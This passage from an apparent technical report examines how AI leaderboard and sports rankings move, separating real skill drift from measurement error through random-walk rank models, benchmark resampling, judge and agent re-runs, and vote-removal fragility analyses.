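Most leaderboards based on votes, however, keep all the old votes in each edition, so successive revisions are uncorrelated even if no model changes. The local level model predicts the same zero correlation for pure drift. Applying the reversal test to the published ratings would therefore misclassify measurement error as drift.

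Comparing editions further apart doesn't solve the problem, because measurement error alone can make rating changes grow with the gap almost as drift does. Suppose each edition adds an equal batch of votes, and the average of one batch has an error variance of 1. After ten editions, the rating has an error variance of 0.1. The change in the rating then has a variance of 0.009 over the next edition, 0.017 over two and 0.033 over five. The five-edition variance is 3.7 times the one-edition variance, compared with 5 times under drift. The variance levels off only over longer gaps, as it approaches its limit of 0.1.

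The test needs separate batches. For a rating that is a simple average, the new votes can be recovered from the totals. If a model has 1500 points after 10,000 votes and 1501 after 11,000, the last 1,000 votes must have averaged

(11,000 × 1501 − 10,000 × 1500) / 1,000 = 1511

Against equally strong opponents, a batch of 1,000 votes has a standard error of about 11 points, so 1511 is consistent with no change. But if both published ratings are rounded to the nearest point, rounding alone can shift the result by up to 10.5 points. A Bradley-Terry rating also depends on the other models' results, so it is better to fit each month's raw votes separately.

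With separate fits, three months could be enough. If 100 unchanged models each contribute one pair of changes, the correlation between the two changes should be −0.5, with a standard error of about 0.07. That standard error assumes independent errors, which is optimistic because the ratings come from shared matchups. A month with more coding questions could also raise the ratings of all the models that are good at coding, and the 100 models would then provide much less evidence than 100 models with independent errors.

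AI leaderboards have an advantage over most sports rankings because the number of votes gives an estimate of σ²ε in advance, so analysts can compare the variance between batches directly with 2σ²ε. Sampling alone should typically make two batches of 1,000 votes differ by about 16 points, and two batches of 10,000 votes differ by about 5 points.

The drift rate is a variance and can't be negative, so random error can produce a small positive estimate even for an AI model that never changes. *On the probability of estimating a deterministic component* (1990) finds that how the estimate behaves in this case depends crucially on the initial conditions for the local level model. A small fitted drift is therefore not enough to show that a developer has changed a model.

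If one model alone shows a large and persistent drift, its developer may have updated it without renaming it. If many unchanged models drift in the same month, a change in the prompts, the voters or the leaderboard's rules is more likely. Glicko would make old ratings less certain as time passes, which makes sense for athletes. For an unchanged AI model, it makes sense only to the extent that the test itself is changing.

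## Random-walk models tested on sports and games rankings

Separating skill drift from error requires scores or match results, but archived rankings often list only names and ranks. Some researchers, many of them physicists at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, have therefore modeled the ranks directly by moving competitors around a list at random. These random-walk models don't represent matches or skill, but they reproduce much of the movement in real rankings.

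### Rank diversity in twelve sports and games

*Universal temporal features of rankings in competitive sports and games* (Morales, Sánchez and colleagues, 2016) covers six rankings: men's tennis, men's chess, golf, poker, football clubs and national football teams. The rankings ranged in size from 150 national teams to 13,500 chess players. In 2021 Morales and colleagues extended the work to twelve rankings, adding women's chess, snowboarding, video game earnings, goalscorers in club football and two series of NASCAR stock-car races.

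Both papers rely on rank diversity, the number of different holders of a place divided by the number of editions of the ranking. Six men held first place in tennis between May 2003 and December 2010. The record has 400 weekly editions, so first place has a rank diversity of 6/400, or 0.015.

In most of the rankings, diversity is low at the top, rises through the middle and levels off further down. The 2016 paper describes this with an S-shaped curve:

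d(k) ≈ d_max × Φ((log₁₀ k − μ)/σ)

Here k is the place, d_max is the highest diversity in the ranking, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.5, diversity rises mostly between places 10 and 1,000 and reaches half its maximum at place 100.

When the researchers plotted diversity against (log₁₀ k − μ)/σ, the curves for different sports nearly coincided. They took this as a sign that ranks behave alike whatever the sport or scoring method. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rescaling gives every curve the same midpoint and steepness, which would bring any roughly S-shaped curves close together.

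Two rankings did not fit the curve in 2021. One was video game earnings, which had only 14 yearly editions. The other was FIFA's ranking of national teams, where diversity falls again toward the bottom, while the fitted curve can only rise. The 2016 paper had counted the same FIFA data as a success. FIFA's list is nearly closed, so almost the same teams appear in every edition. The weakest teams cannot fall any further and few newcomers displace them, so the last places are stable too.

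Rank diversity also does not depend on the order of the editions. Suppose first place over four editions goes to A, A, B, B in one league and A, B, A, B in another. In the first league, B may have overtaken A for good, while in the second, the two may be equally strong and trading places by luck. The diversity is 0.5 in both. Diversity curves therefore cannot separate drift from error, because the two differ only in how changes follow one another.

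Morales and colleagues also calculated the change probability, the share of steps between editions at which a place changes holder. This measure does depend on order, and is 1/3 in the first league and 1 in the second. In the real rankings it was closely correlated with diversity and usually higher, partly because a place with n different holders must change hands at least n − 1 times.

Another of their measures, rank entropy, was close to 1 in most of the rankings, which they interpret as low predictability. But entropy reaches 1 whenever all the holders of a place held it equally often. If two teams swapped first place every week, the entropy of first place would be 1, even though the next leader would be completely predictable.

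### A random push proportional to rank

The model in both papers has a single parameter, σ̂. At each edition, the competitor in place k receives a provisional position

k̃ = k + G

where G is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ̂k. Sorting the provisional positions gives the new ranking, and the process starts again from there.

The push grows with place k, so the top competitors move least. If σ̂ is 0.1, the pushes at places 1 and 2 have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, and the chance that the two competitors swap places is about 4 in a million. The chance is 25 percent for places 10 and 11, and 47 percent for places 100 and 101.

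An original calculation suggests why a push proportional to rank is reasonable. It assumes that ratings fall with the logarithm of rank, so the competitor in place k has a rating of a − c ln k. A competitor who loses δ points then drops from place k to place k × e^(δ/c). With c at 50, a loss of 5 points costs about one place at rank 10 and about ten places at rank 100. Leaders can therefore move fewer places even if they are no more consistent than the rest, because they have fewer rivals with similar ratings.

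The researchers chose σ̂ for each ranking so that the simulated diversity matched the real diversity as closely as possible. The model therefore predicts only how movement varies from the top of a ranking to the bottom, not how much the ranking moves. It predicted this variation fairly well for every ranking in the 2021 paper except FIFA's.

The model also failed at the top, where real places always had more holders than simulated ones. The example with σ̂ at 0.1 shows how this can happen. The model puts first and second one place apart, which is a wide gap compared with a push of 0.1 or 0.2, whereas real leaders may be separated by a single rating point. For the top two to have even a 5 percent chance of swapping, σ̂ would have to be about 0.27, and the middle of the list would then move far more. This weakness matters for applying the model to AI, because leaderboard readers care most about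 the top places.

Morales and colleagues write that ranks may change quickly in a sport because chance matters more than talent there, or because the sport is more competitive. They leave it to further work to determine whether the shape of their curves can measure "randomness" or "competitiveness". The two are hard to separate because a ranking moves whenever chance is large relative to the gaps between competitors, so doubling the luck has much the same effect on the order as halving the gaps.

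### Stable scores, unstable ranks

Blumm, Ghoshal and colleagues (2012), in *Dynamics of Ranking Processes in Complex Systems*, built a model around this comparison of noise with gaps. Each item i has a share xᵢ of the total score, which changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = Aᵢxᵢ^α + Bxᵢ^β ξᵢ(t) − φ(t)xᵢ

Aᵢ is the item's "fitness", its built-in tendency to gain share. The second term adds random noise ξᵢ of strength B, and the third keeps the shares adding up to 1. The exponents α and β set how growth and noise depend on an item's current share.

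Each item's fitness is fixed in this model, and the stability of scores and ranks depends on B. Above a critical value of B, an item's share varies over several orders of magnitude, so neither scores nor ranks are stable. Below it, scores are stable because each share fluctuates around a level that depends on the item's fitness. Ranks are stable only if B is low enough that the expected gap between an item and the next one down is larger than the typical fluctuation. When B is between these two thresholds, every score is stable but neighbours keep swapping places.

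Blumm and colleagues tested this on six datasets, none from sport. Word use, companies' market values and Medicare diagnoses had stable ranks and a B of about 0.001. Citations of physics papers, Twitter hashtags and Wikipedia page views had unstable ranks and a B between 0.01 and 0.1.

The equation describes shares of a total, so it doesn't apply directly to Elo ratings, but we can still compare the gaps between ratings with their fluctuations. Among the world's top chess players, the ratings of adjacent players differ by less than the typical rating error, so these players would keep trading places even if each player's strength stayed constant for years.

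The noise in this model can be real change rather than measurement error, though. When a company's market value fluctuates, the company really is worth more or less on the stock market that day. A large B shows only that scores move erratically, which can happen even when they are measured accurately.

*Stochastic equations and cities* (Barthelemy, 2023), a review of models of city growth, calls the model a useful guide to how scores and ranks are related but advises against trusting its details. The review also notes that the model has a fixed set of items, so nothing can enter or leave. The model therefore leaves out one of the main causes of movement on an AI leaderboard, the constant arrival of new AI models.

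### Displacement and replacement

Iñiguez and colleagues fitted a single model that includes entry and exit to 30 rankings, nine of them from sports and games. The others include rankings of words, scientists, companies, cities, metro stations and hyenas in a Kenyan population.

The model has N competitors, of whom only the top N₀ appear on the published list. The visible fraction is p = N₀/N. Between two editions the model takes N small steps, and two things can happen at each:

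- With probability τ, a randomly chosen competitor jumps to a randomly chosen place, and everyone in between shifts by one.
- With probability ν, a newcomer takes over the place of a randomly chosen competitor, who disappears for good.

The average competitor therefore jumps τ times per edition, and a fraction of about ν of the pool is new each time.

Flux, the chance that a listed competitor is gone by the next edition, follows almost directly. The competitor avoids replacement with probability e^(−ν) and avoids jumping with probability e^(−τ). A competitor who does jump lands back on the list with probability p. Putting these together gives

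F = 1 − e^(−ν)[p + (1 − p)e^(−τ)]

The turnover rate ȯ is the average increase in turnover per edition. In a long record it approaches

ȯ = ν(ν + τ)/(ν + pτ)

A short argument leads to the same formula. About νN newcomers join the pool per edition. A newcomer lands directly on the list with probability p. A newcomer who starts below it may later jump onto the list, at rate pτ, or lose their place in the pool to someone newer, at rate ν. The jump comes first with probability pτ/(ν + pτ), so a newcomer's chance of ever reaching the list is p(ν + τ)/(ν + pτ). Multiplying this by νN and dividing by the list length pN gives ȯ. Both formulas ignore the small shifts that move competitors across the bottom edge of the list.

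Take a pool of 100 with a published top 40, so that p is 0.4, and let τ be 0.2 and ν be 0.1. The flux is

F = 1 − 0.905 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.819) = 0.19

so between seven and eight of the 40 names change from one edition to the next. The turnover rate is

ȯ = 0.1 × 0.3/(0.1 + 0.08) = 0.17

which amounts to six or seven names per edition that have never been on the list before. The remaining entrants, about one per edition, are returning.

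The model also produces a stable top without giving anyone an advantage. A competitor who isn't jumping moves only when someone else jumps past. If a fraction r of the pool is ranked above that competitor, the chance that a given jump crosses their position is about 2r(1 − r). That is 50 percent in the middle of the pool and about 2 percent at a distance of 1 percent from either end. A nearly closed list such as FIFA's includes both stable ends, while an open list leaves out the bottom of the pool, so only its top looks stable. The model thus accounts for the FIFA pattern that the proportional push could not reproduce. It also shows that a stable top is not by itself evidence that the leaders are better.

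### Fitting the two rates

To fit an open list, Iñiguez and colleagues set N to the number of competitors who ever appeared on it, which fixes p. They then take the flux and the turnover rate from the data and solve the two equations for τ and ν. The turnover equation can be rearranged as

τ = ν(ȯ − ν)/(ν − pȯ)

which leaves one unknown for the flux equation to determine. This can't work for a closed list, where flux and turnover growth are both zero. There they set ν to zero and obtain τ from the share of the top half that is still in the top half one edition later.

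Their estimates for seven of the sports rankings are as follows.

| Ranking | Time between editions | Flux | Turnover rate | τ | ν |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Golf | Week | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Tennis (men) | Week | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Poker | Week | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.006 |
| Club football goalscorers | Week | 0.134 | 0.096 | 0.138 | 0.031 |
| Chess (men) | Month | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.004 |
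| National football teams | Month | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.000 |
| NASCAR, Busch Series | Year | 0.365 | 0.239 | 0.474 | 0.046 |

The NASCAR series has 35 times the turnover rate τ of tennis per edition, but tennis has slightly more turnover over a year. The model turns a rate of τ into roughly 1 − (1 − τ)^k over k editions, which gives tennis a τ of about 0.51 over a year. Scoring rules also affect turnover. The golf ranking averages results over two years, so one week's tournaments can hardly change it.

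Iñiguez and colleagues also report that most open rankings fall on one "universal curve". They rescale the two rates as

τᵣ = τ/[p(1 − p)ȯ] and νᵣ = (ν − pȯ)/ȯ

and find that the product τᵣνᵣ is close to 1. This looks like a law of rankings, but most of it comes from the fitting procedure. Substituting the rearranged turnover equation into these definitions gives

τᵣνᵣ = (1 + νᵣ/p)(1 − νᵣ/(1 − p))

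which is close to 1 for any data at all, as long as νᵣ is small compared with p and 1 − p. The invented top 40 has a τᵣ of 5 and a νᵣ of 0.2, so it lies on the curve as well. The agreement between rankings on this point says little about how real competitors move.

### What the fitted rates absorb

Iñiguez and colleagues attribute displacement to changes in score. A tennis player's points can change because the player has improved, because an opponent was injured, or because last year's points have expired. All of these move the player's name in the ranking, and the fit uses only names, so τ combines their effects.

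The two pools from the previous section, one with only measurement error and the other with only drift, have the same expected flux between consecutive editions. A fit to just two editions would therefore have the same inputs, on average, and give the same τ for both pools. Over a longer record, the drifting pool would bring more names onto the list, which would change the estimates of p, τ and ν, but a larger pool of closely matched players could have the same effect.

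Even ν may not measure how often newcomers replace existing players. In the earlier example of 100 equally strong chess players whose skill never changes, suppose that half of the top ten changes between editions and that all 100 players have appeared in it after 101 editions. Then p is 0.1, the flux is 0.5, and the turnover rate is (10 − 1)/100, or 0.09. Solving the equations gives a τ of 0.8 and a ν of 0.01. Taken literally, this ν means that a newcomer replaced about one player per edition, or about 100 players in total, even though nobody joined or left the game. The fitted value treats players who reach the top ten for the first time as new to the game. This is this report's own calculation, but it follows directly from the published procedure, which gives every open list a positive ν.

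Comparing editions further apart provides a partial check, because fresh measurement error alone doesn't make flux grow with the gap. In the model, flux does grow, because displacements accumulate. With p = 0.4, τ = 0.2 and no replacement, it rises from 0.11 over one edition to 0.38 over five. Flux also rose when Iñiguez and colleagues skipped editions in their data, so fresh measurement error can't be the whole explanation. But luck could still explain the rise in sports rankings that carry results over from one edition to the next. As new matches replace old ones, lucky results accumulate in the order much as real changes do, at least until the whole window has been renewed.

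### A league in which every team has equal chances

Sports economists have a simpler and stricter null model, in which every team is equally likely to finish in any position each season, whatever happened the year before. Buzzacchi, Szymanski and Valletti used it in 2003 to compare competitive balance in leagues with and without promotion and relegation.

For a fixed league of n teams, the expected number of different teams that finish in the top m at least once in T seasons is

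n[1 − (1 − m/n)^T]

If each team in a league of 20 has a 20 percent chance of a top-four finish each season, about 18 of the 20 teams should finish there at least once in ten seasons, which is a turnover of 4.5. The flux should be 0.8, because each of the top four has an 80 percent chance of dropping out the following season.

If only eight teams had reached the top four in those ten seasons, equal chances could not plausibly explain it, but constant skill could. Eight rich clubs that were permanently stronger than the other twelve could share the top places for decades, with luck deciding the order each year. Low turnover is evidence that teams differ in strength, but it doesn't show whether any team's strength has changed.

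An AI leaderboard would fail this test because a small model from 2023 clearly doesn't have the same chance of leading as the newest large one. Rejecting the hypothesis of equal chances would therefore not be evidence of progress.

### Good fits to exact counts and to earthquakes

The displacement model fits rankings that change for very different reasons, so a good fit reveals little about causes. Mexico City's metro stations, ranked by daily passenger entries, have a τ of 0.20. Passenger counts are nearly exact, so changes in this ranking mostly reflect real changes in how many people use each station. Japanese regions, ranked by the average magnitude of each month's earthquakes, have a τ of 0.78, and their order changes mostly by chance, depending on which earthquakes happen to strike that month.

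In a post about the study, *Rankings, they all look the same to me*, one of the researchers calls the random-walk model "a sort of null model" for testing whether anything specific to each system is going on. They did not set out to measure luck. A good fit means that random movement is enough to produce the observed pattern of stability, but skill may still have caused every move. Similarly, coin tosses can describe the sequence of boys and girls born in a hospital, although each baby's sex has a definite biological cause.

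Departures from the model are more informative. Iñiguez and colleagues found that flux in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, jumped during financial crises, and they suggest using such deviations to detect shocks. In the invented top 40, between seven and eight names should leave per edition, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 if departures are independent. An edition in which 16 left would deserve a closer look, though the count alone could not show whether the cause was a change in the rules, a wave of strong newcomers or a faulty batch of data.

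They also found that in most of the rankings, competitors near the top were more likely to be there many editions later than the model predicts. In the model, a competitor who has jumped once is as likely to be at the bottom as at the top, whatever their former place. Lasting differences in strength would make the chance of being near the top decline more slowly, as it does in the data, because a strong player who drops after a few bad results tends to climb back. Iñiguez and colleagues suggest a more neutral change to the model, letting some competitors jump more often than others. Ranks alone may not be enough to choose between the two explanations. For an AI model with fixed weights, repeating the test is a more direct way to find out how far its results stray from its own level.

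## Measuring the same AI models again: resampling, re-runs and dropped votes

When the same released AI model is measured again, its ability hasn't changed, so any movement in rank comes from the measurement. The expected movement depends on whether the repeat replaces the tasks, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts or the votes. Some of these sources of error never cause churn on a live leaderboard.

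### New tasks and the winner's curse

A test with 500 tasks is a sample of all the tasks it could have contained. A model that happens to suit the chosen 500 scores above its true level. The model in first place is more likely than most to have had that luck, so its score tends to overstate its true level. This effect is called the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulate two models that truly solve 50 and 50.5 percent of tasks. On random sets of 500 tasks, the worse model came first 43 percent of the time. The winner's score averaged 51.5 percent, although its true rate averaged only 50.3 percent. This inflation practically disappeared when the true gap was 10 points, because the better model almost always won without needing luck.

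If two models are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's score is inflated by σ/√π on average, where σ is the standard error of one score. With σ at 2.2 points, as in the simulation, that is about 1.3 points. For ten such models, it is 1.54σ, or 3.4 points. Real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so much of their error is shared and the inflation is smaller.

Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from a single set of results with a method called the m-out-of-N bootstrap:

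1. Draw m of the N tasks at random, with replacement. They set m to N^0.9, which gives 268 draws for a test of 500 tasks. Each drawn task brings along the results of all the models, so a task that is hard for everyone stays hard for everyone.
2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks. For each place, record how far the model's score on the draw exceeds its score on the full test.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, take the average, and multiply it by √(m/N), because a smaller draw is noisier than the full test.

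Drawing all N tasks treats the observed gaps between models as real, so a model that led by luck would keep its lead in most of the draws. With fewer tasks, the noise in each draw is larger than the small gaps, so closely matched models have nearly equal chances of coming first. In simulations designed to resemble SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction with fewer tasks reduced this error to 0.21 points, while drawing all N tasks reduced it to 0.46.

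The same draws show how stable each model's rank is. A rank probability matrix has a row for each model and a column for each rank, and each entry is the share of draws in which that model had that rank. From each row, Xu and colleagues take an interval that covers the middle 80 percent of the model's ranks. They then go down the leaderboard and add models to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one rank. If each interval only had to overlap with the next one, a chain of overlaps could put the first and fiftieth models in the same tier.

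In February 2026, SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, each combining a model with an agent program that lets it search and edit code. Two entries, both using Claude Opus 4.5, tied for first at 79.2 percent. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is inflated by 0.9 points, slightly more than the typical rise in the top score during 2025. The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the resampling draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26.4 percent. Thirteen entries shared the top tier.

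The top tier grows to 29 entries with 99 percent intervals and shrinks to four if all the tasks from one code repository vary together, though the test's 12 repositories are few for such a calculation. The estimated inflation changes less. For first place alone, before averaging over the tie, it is 1.12 points with the standard method and 1.16 with repositories kept together, though smaller values of m raise it to as much as 1.9.

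The rank probabilities also somewhat understate real leads, because a draw of 268 tasks is noisier than the full test. In the two-model example with a 10-point gap, the better model came first in 97 percent of the draws, but it would come first in about 99.9 percent of full tests.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Estimated inflation (points) | Models in top tier |
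| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two benchmarks with only 50 tasks have the largest inflation. For closely matched models, inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many tasks. Tau2 Telecom has little inflation despite having few tasks because its top model is well ahead.

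To check the correction on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the first-placed model's score differed between the halves by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction cut this to 0.73. Because each half has fewer tasks, these errors are about 1.4 times what they would be on the full benchmark. The correction reduced the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but still left 3.2 points on LiveBench instruction following.

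All of this concerns what would happen if the benchmark had other tasks. When a leaderboard's task set is fixed, a model that suits those tasks keeps its advantage in every edition. The ranking can stay wrong for years without changing, and counting turnover would not reveal the error. On Arena, visitors keep bringing new prompts, so the same kind of error varies over time and does cause turnover.

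### The same answers, judged again

Some benchmarks use an AI model to judge answers. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) tested how much the judge's verdicts vary when everything else stays the same. Ten AI models answered each prompt once, and the judge compared each answer with a fixed reference answer ten times. The judge's version stayed the same, and its temperature, the setting that controls randomness in its output, was zero.

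The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still gave different verdicts in two runs on 4.9 percent of the comparisons in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 prompts. Over ten runs, the verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of comparisons, and on those, two runs differed about 40 percent of the time. Yet the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs.

An original calculation shows how these results fit together. The variance of a verdict is half the average squared difference between two runs. A verdict counts as 0, ½ or 1, so the squared difference is never more than 1, and the variance can be at most half the rate of disagreement, or 0.025. If the judge's errors on different prompts are independent, a model's win rate over 500 prompts has a standard deviation of at most

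√(0.025/500) ≈ 0.007

or 0.7 percentage points. With a new set of 500 prompts, by contrast, a win rate near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the score.

The stable top five therefore does not contradict Xu and colleagues' uncertain top tier. Ayyagari's re-runs keep the same prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot change the order from one run to the next. When Ayyagari resampled the prompts, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate with 95 percent confidence. When the prompts were fixed and only the judge varied, 3 of the 9 were too close. When both varied, the number was still 6, so a perfectly consistent judge would have left the same number of pairs unresolved.

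Three other judges, all versions of Anthropic's Claude, had less stable top fives.

| Judge | Verdicts that differ between two runs | Pairs of runs with a different top five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 36–56% |

Haiku's verdicts almost never changed between runs, but its top five changed about as often as those of the Sonnet judges. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place under Haiku, and in three of the ten runs they were exactly tied, so a single changed verdict could swap them. Gemini's verdicts were as inconsistent as Sonnet 4.5's, but the gap below its fifth place was evidently wide enough to keep the noise from changing its top five. As in sports rankings, we can't infer much about the noise from the amount of churn unless we also know the gaps between competitors.

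Replacing the judge can change a ranking more than re-running the same judge. On Arena-Hard, the judges Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off the longer answers, which the two judges may have treated differently. More re-runs wouldn't remove this kind of disagreement, because each judge mostly gives the same verdicts each time.

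### The same tasks, attempted again

Ayyagari held the answers fixed, but an AI agent that attempts the same task twice may succeed once and fail once. Agents work through long sequences of steps, so a small early difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open-weight models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model with two agent programs and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times.

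The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. In principle, the model then always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). But tiny rounding differences in the hardware, which depend partly on how the server groups requests, can still change which token ranks as most probable.

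In two runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, then phrased its next step slightly differently in each run. In one run, it searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Other benchmarks from 2026 show similar variation:

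- *WatchPoint*: *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a web development agent at temperature zero, and 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail.
- *AgentLens*: *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times. Its overall index, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 0.94, but half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others.
- *ORAgentBench*: *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave an agent 107 planning and optimization problems three times. The agent solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 every time. Easy problems still had the highest success rate and hard ones the lowest.

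Here too, averaging explains why results on single tasks vary much more than totals. In *WatchPoint*, task results changed 11.5 percent of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.058 per task. If the tasks vary independently, the average of all 980 has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The standard deviation for a single project of 20 tasks is more than 5 points, and some projects' success rates swung by 25 points or more.

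Adding the run-to-run error to the usual standard error would count it twice. If a model attempts each task once, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) already covers the luck of both the tasks and the run. For example, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks with the simpler agent program, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.1 points, so variation between runs accounts for about a quarter of the variance. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4 percent with the other program, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Its standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, so the share is about half. These shares are rough, since ten runs give only an approximate standard deviation, but they suggest that much of the error stays the same when a model repeats the same test.

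How many runs a comparison needs follows from a standard formula. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5 percent significance level, each agent needs about

n = 15.7σ²/d²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With σ at 1.5, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a 2-point difference takes 9 runs and a 1-point difference takes 36. Even 36 runs would only show which agent is better on these 500 tasks. The luck of the tasks would remain, and only more tasks could reduce it.

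Leaderboard entries rarely get that many runs. With a σ of 1.5, two equally good entries with one run each would typically differ by 2.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, first and fifth place were 2.4 points apart. The best systems may be steadier than the models Bjarnason and colleagues tested, which solved about 64 percent at most. But close results are still hard to interpret for newer models. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, ran its closed models three times and its open ones once, and warns that a difference of about 0.01 in its grade, like that between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, does not establish a ranking.

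If a leaderboard keeps the score from an entry's first run, that score permanently includes the random error from that run. Two incumbents will then never swap places, however close they are, unless a score is corrected. All other churn will come from new entries and removals. In the local level model, this means each entry's measurement error is drawn only once, so the reversal test cannot detect it. Estimating the size of that error requires new runs.

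### Ranking by general ability

Another way to look for error in a leaderboard is to ask whether its average score measures what readers think it does. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, reanalysed the answers of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks into one score. They assumed that the chance of a correct answer follows the same kind of curve as in the Bradley-Terry model:

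P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·g + c·s − b)))

Here g is the model's general ability, s is its ability specific to that benchmark, and b is the question's difficulty. The constants a and c describe how much the question depends on each ability. The analysis also accounts for each model's size, how its developers tuned it and who submitted it.

Ranking the models by g instead of by their published scores mostly preserved the overall order. The rank correlation was 0.86, and about 17 percent of pairs changed order. About 90 percent of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1 percent did. In the bottom 1 percent, 64 percent of the models stayed.

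Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are very sensitive to noise. But ordinary random error does not seem enough to explain the result, so something must have affected the leaders in particular. If the two rankings were based on normally distributed scores with this correlation, about half of the top 1 percent should have stayed there, according to a calculation made for this report.

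Many of them may have owed their position to a narrow skill. In the analysis, models tuned to follow instructions were slightly lower in general ability but did much better on the part of the instruction-following benchmark that general ability doesn't explain. A model could reach the top of the average this way because it really was better at following instructions. Its lead would count as noise only for a reader who wanted to know about general ability.

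The method may also have moved some models. Estimates of this kind use what is typical for a model's size and contributor to fill in what its answers leave uncertain, which can pull an unusually good small model down toward other small models. The study didn't rerun any of the 4,000 models, so it cannot show how much the top 40 would change if the test were repeated.

### Removing a few votes

Huang and colleagues examined how few votes need to be removed to change the top of a vote-based leaderboard. They used an approximation to find votes with a large effect on the gap between two AI models, removed them and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm that the order had changed. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped first and second place. In both votes, the second-placed model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

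Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the exercise with a related method. Both studies included sports data as well as AI data. The table shows how many votes or matches each study had to remove to change first place.

| Data | Votes or matches | Removed by Huang and colleagues | Removed by Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
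| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 5 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 |

Neither search is guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so the numbers are upper limits. For WebDev Arena they differ by a factor of ten, and the lower one is closer to the true minimum if the two studies treated the data the same way.

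The figure of two votes out of 57,477 measures fragility in the worst case, not the typical variation that a standard error measures. Losing votes at random would almost never remove exactly the two most damaging ones. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely changed.

That test doesn't measure the full effect of chance either, because 30 votes are a tiny part of the data. The formula for successive editions of a refitted leaderboard applies here in reverse. Removing a random fraction f of the votes changes a rating by an amount with variance Vf/(1 − f), where V is the rating's variance before the removal. Removing 30 of 57,477 votes typically changes a rating by only about 2 percent of its standard error, so the order can easily stay the same even if it is very uncertain.

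The worst-case number does contain some information about chance, as another original calculation shows. Suppose two models each have 5,000 votes against similar opponents and win about 70 percent of them. Removing two of the second model's losses raises its win rate by 0.03 points. The standard error of the difference between the two win rates is 0.9 points, about 30 times as much. A lead that removing two votes can reverse is therefore close to a tie, and a new set of votes would reverse it almost half the time.

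A solid lead can look fragile too if there are many votes. In the same example, reversing a lead of two standard errors would require removing about 130 of the 10,000 votes, or 1.3 percent. For an equally convincing lead, the share would be only 0.13 percent if each model had 500,000 votes, and about 10 percent if each had 50. The percentage falls as the number of votes grows because the standard error shrinks, so a smaller lead becomes convincing.

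This makes the small tennis dataset hard to compare with the others. It has only 278 matches among ten players, or about 56 matches each. By the same rough arithmetic, six matches correspond to a lead of around one standard error, which is too little to say with confidence who was the best player. The lead appears far more secure when measured as a percentage, because removing six matches takes out 2.2 percent of the data, against 0.003 percent for Chatbot Arena. The Bradley-Terry fit also treats any real change in a player's strength during the period as noise, which is much less of a problem for AI models with fixed weights.

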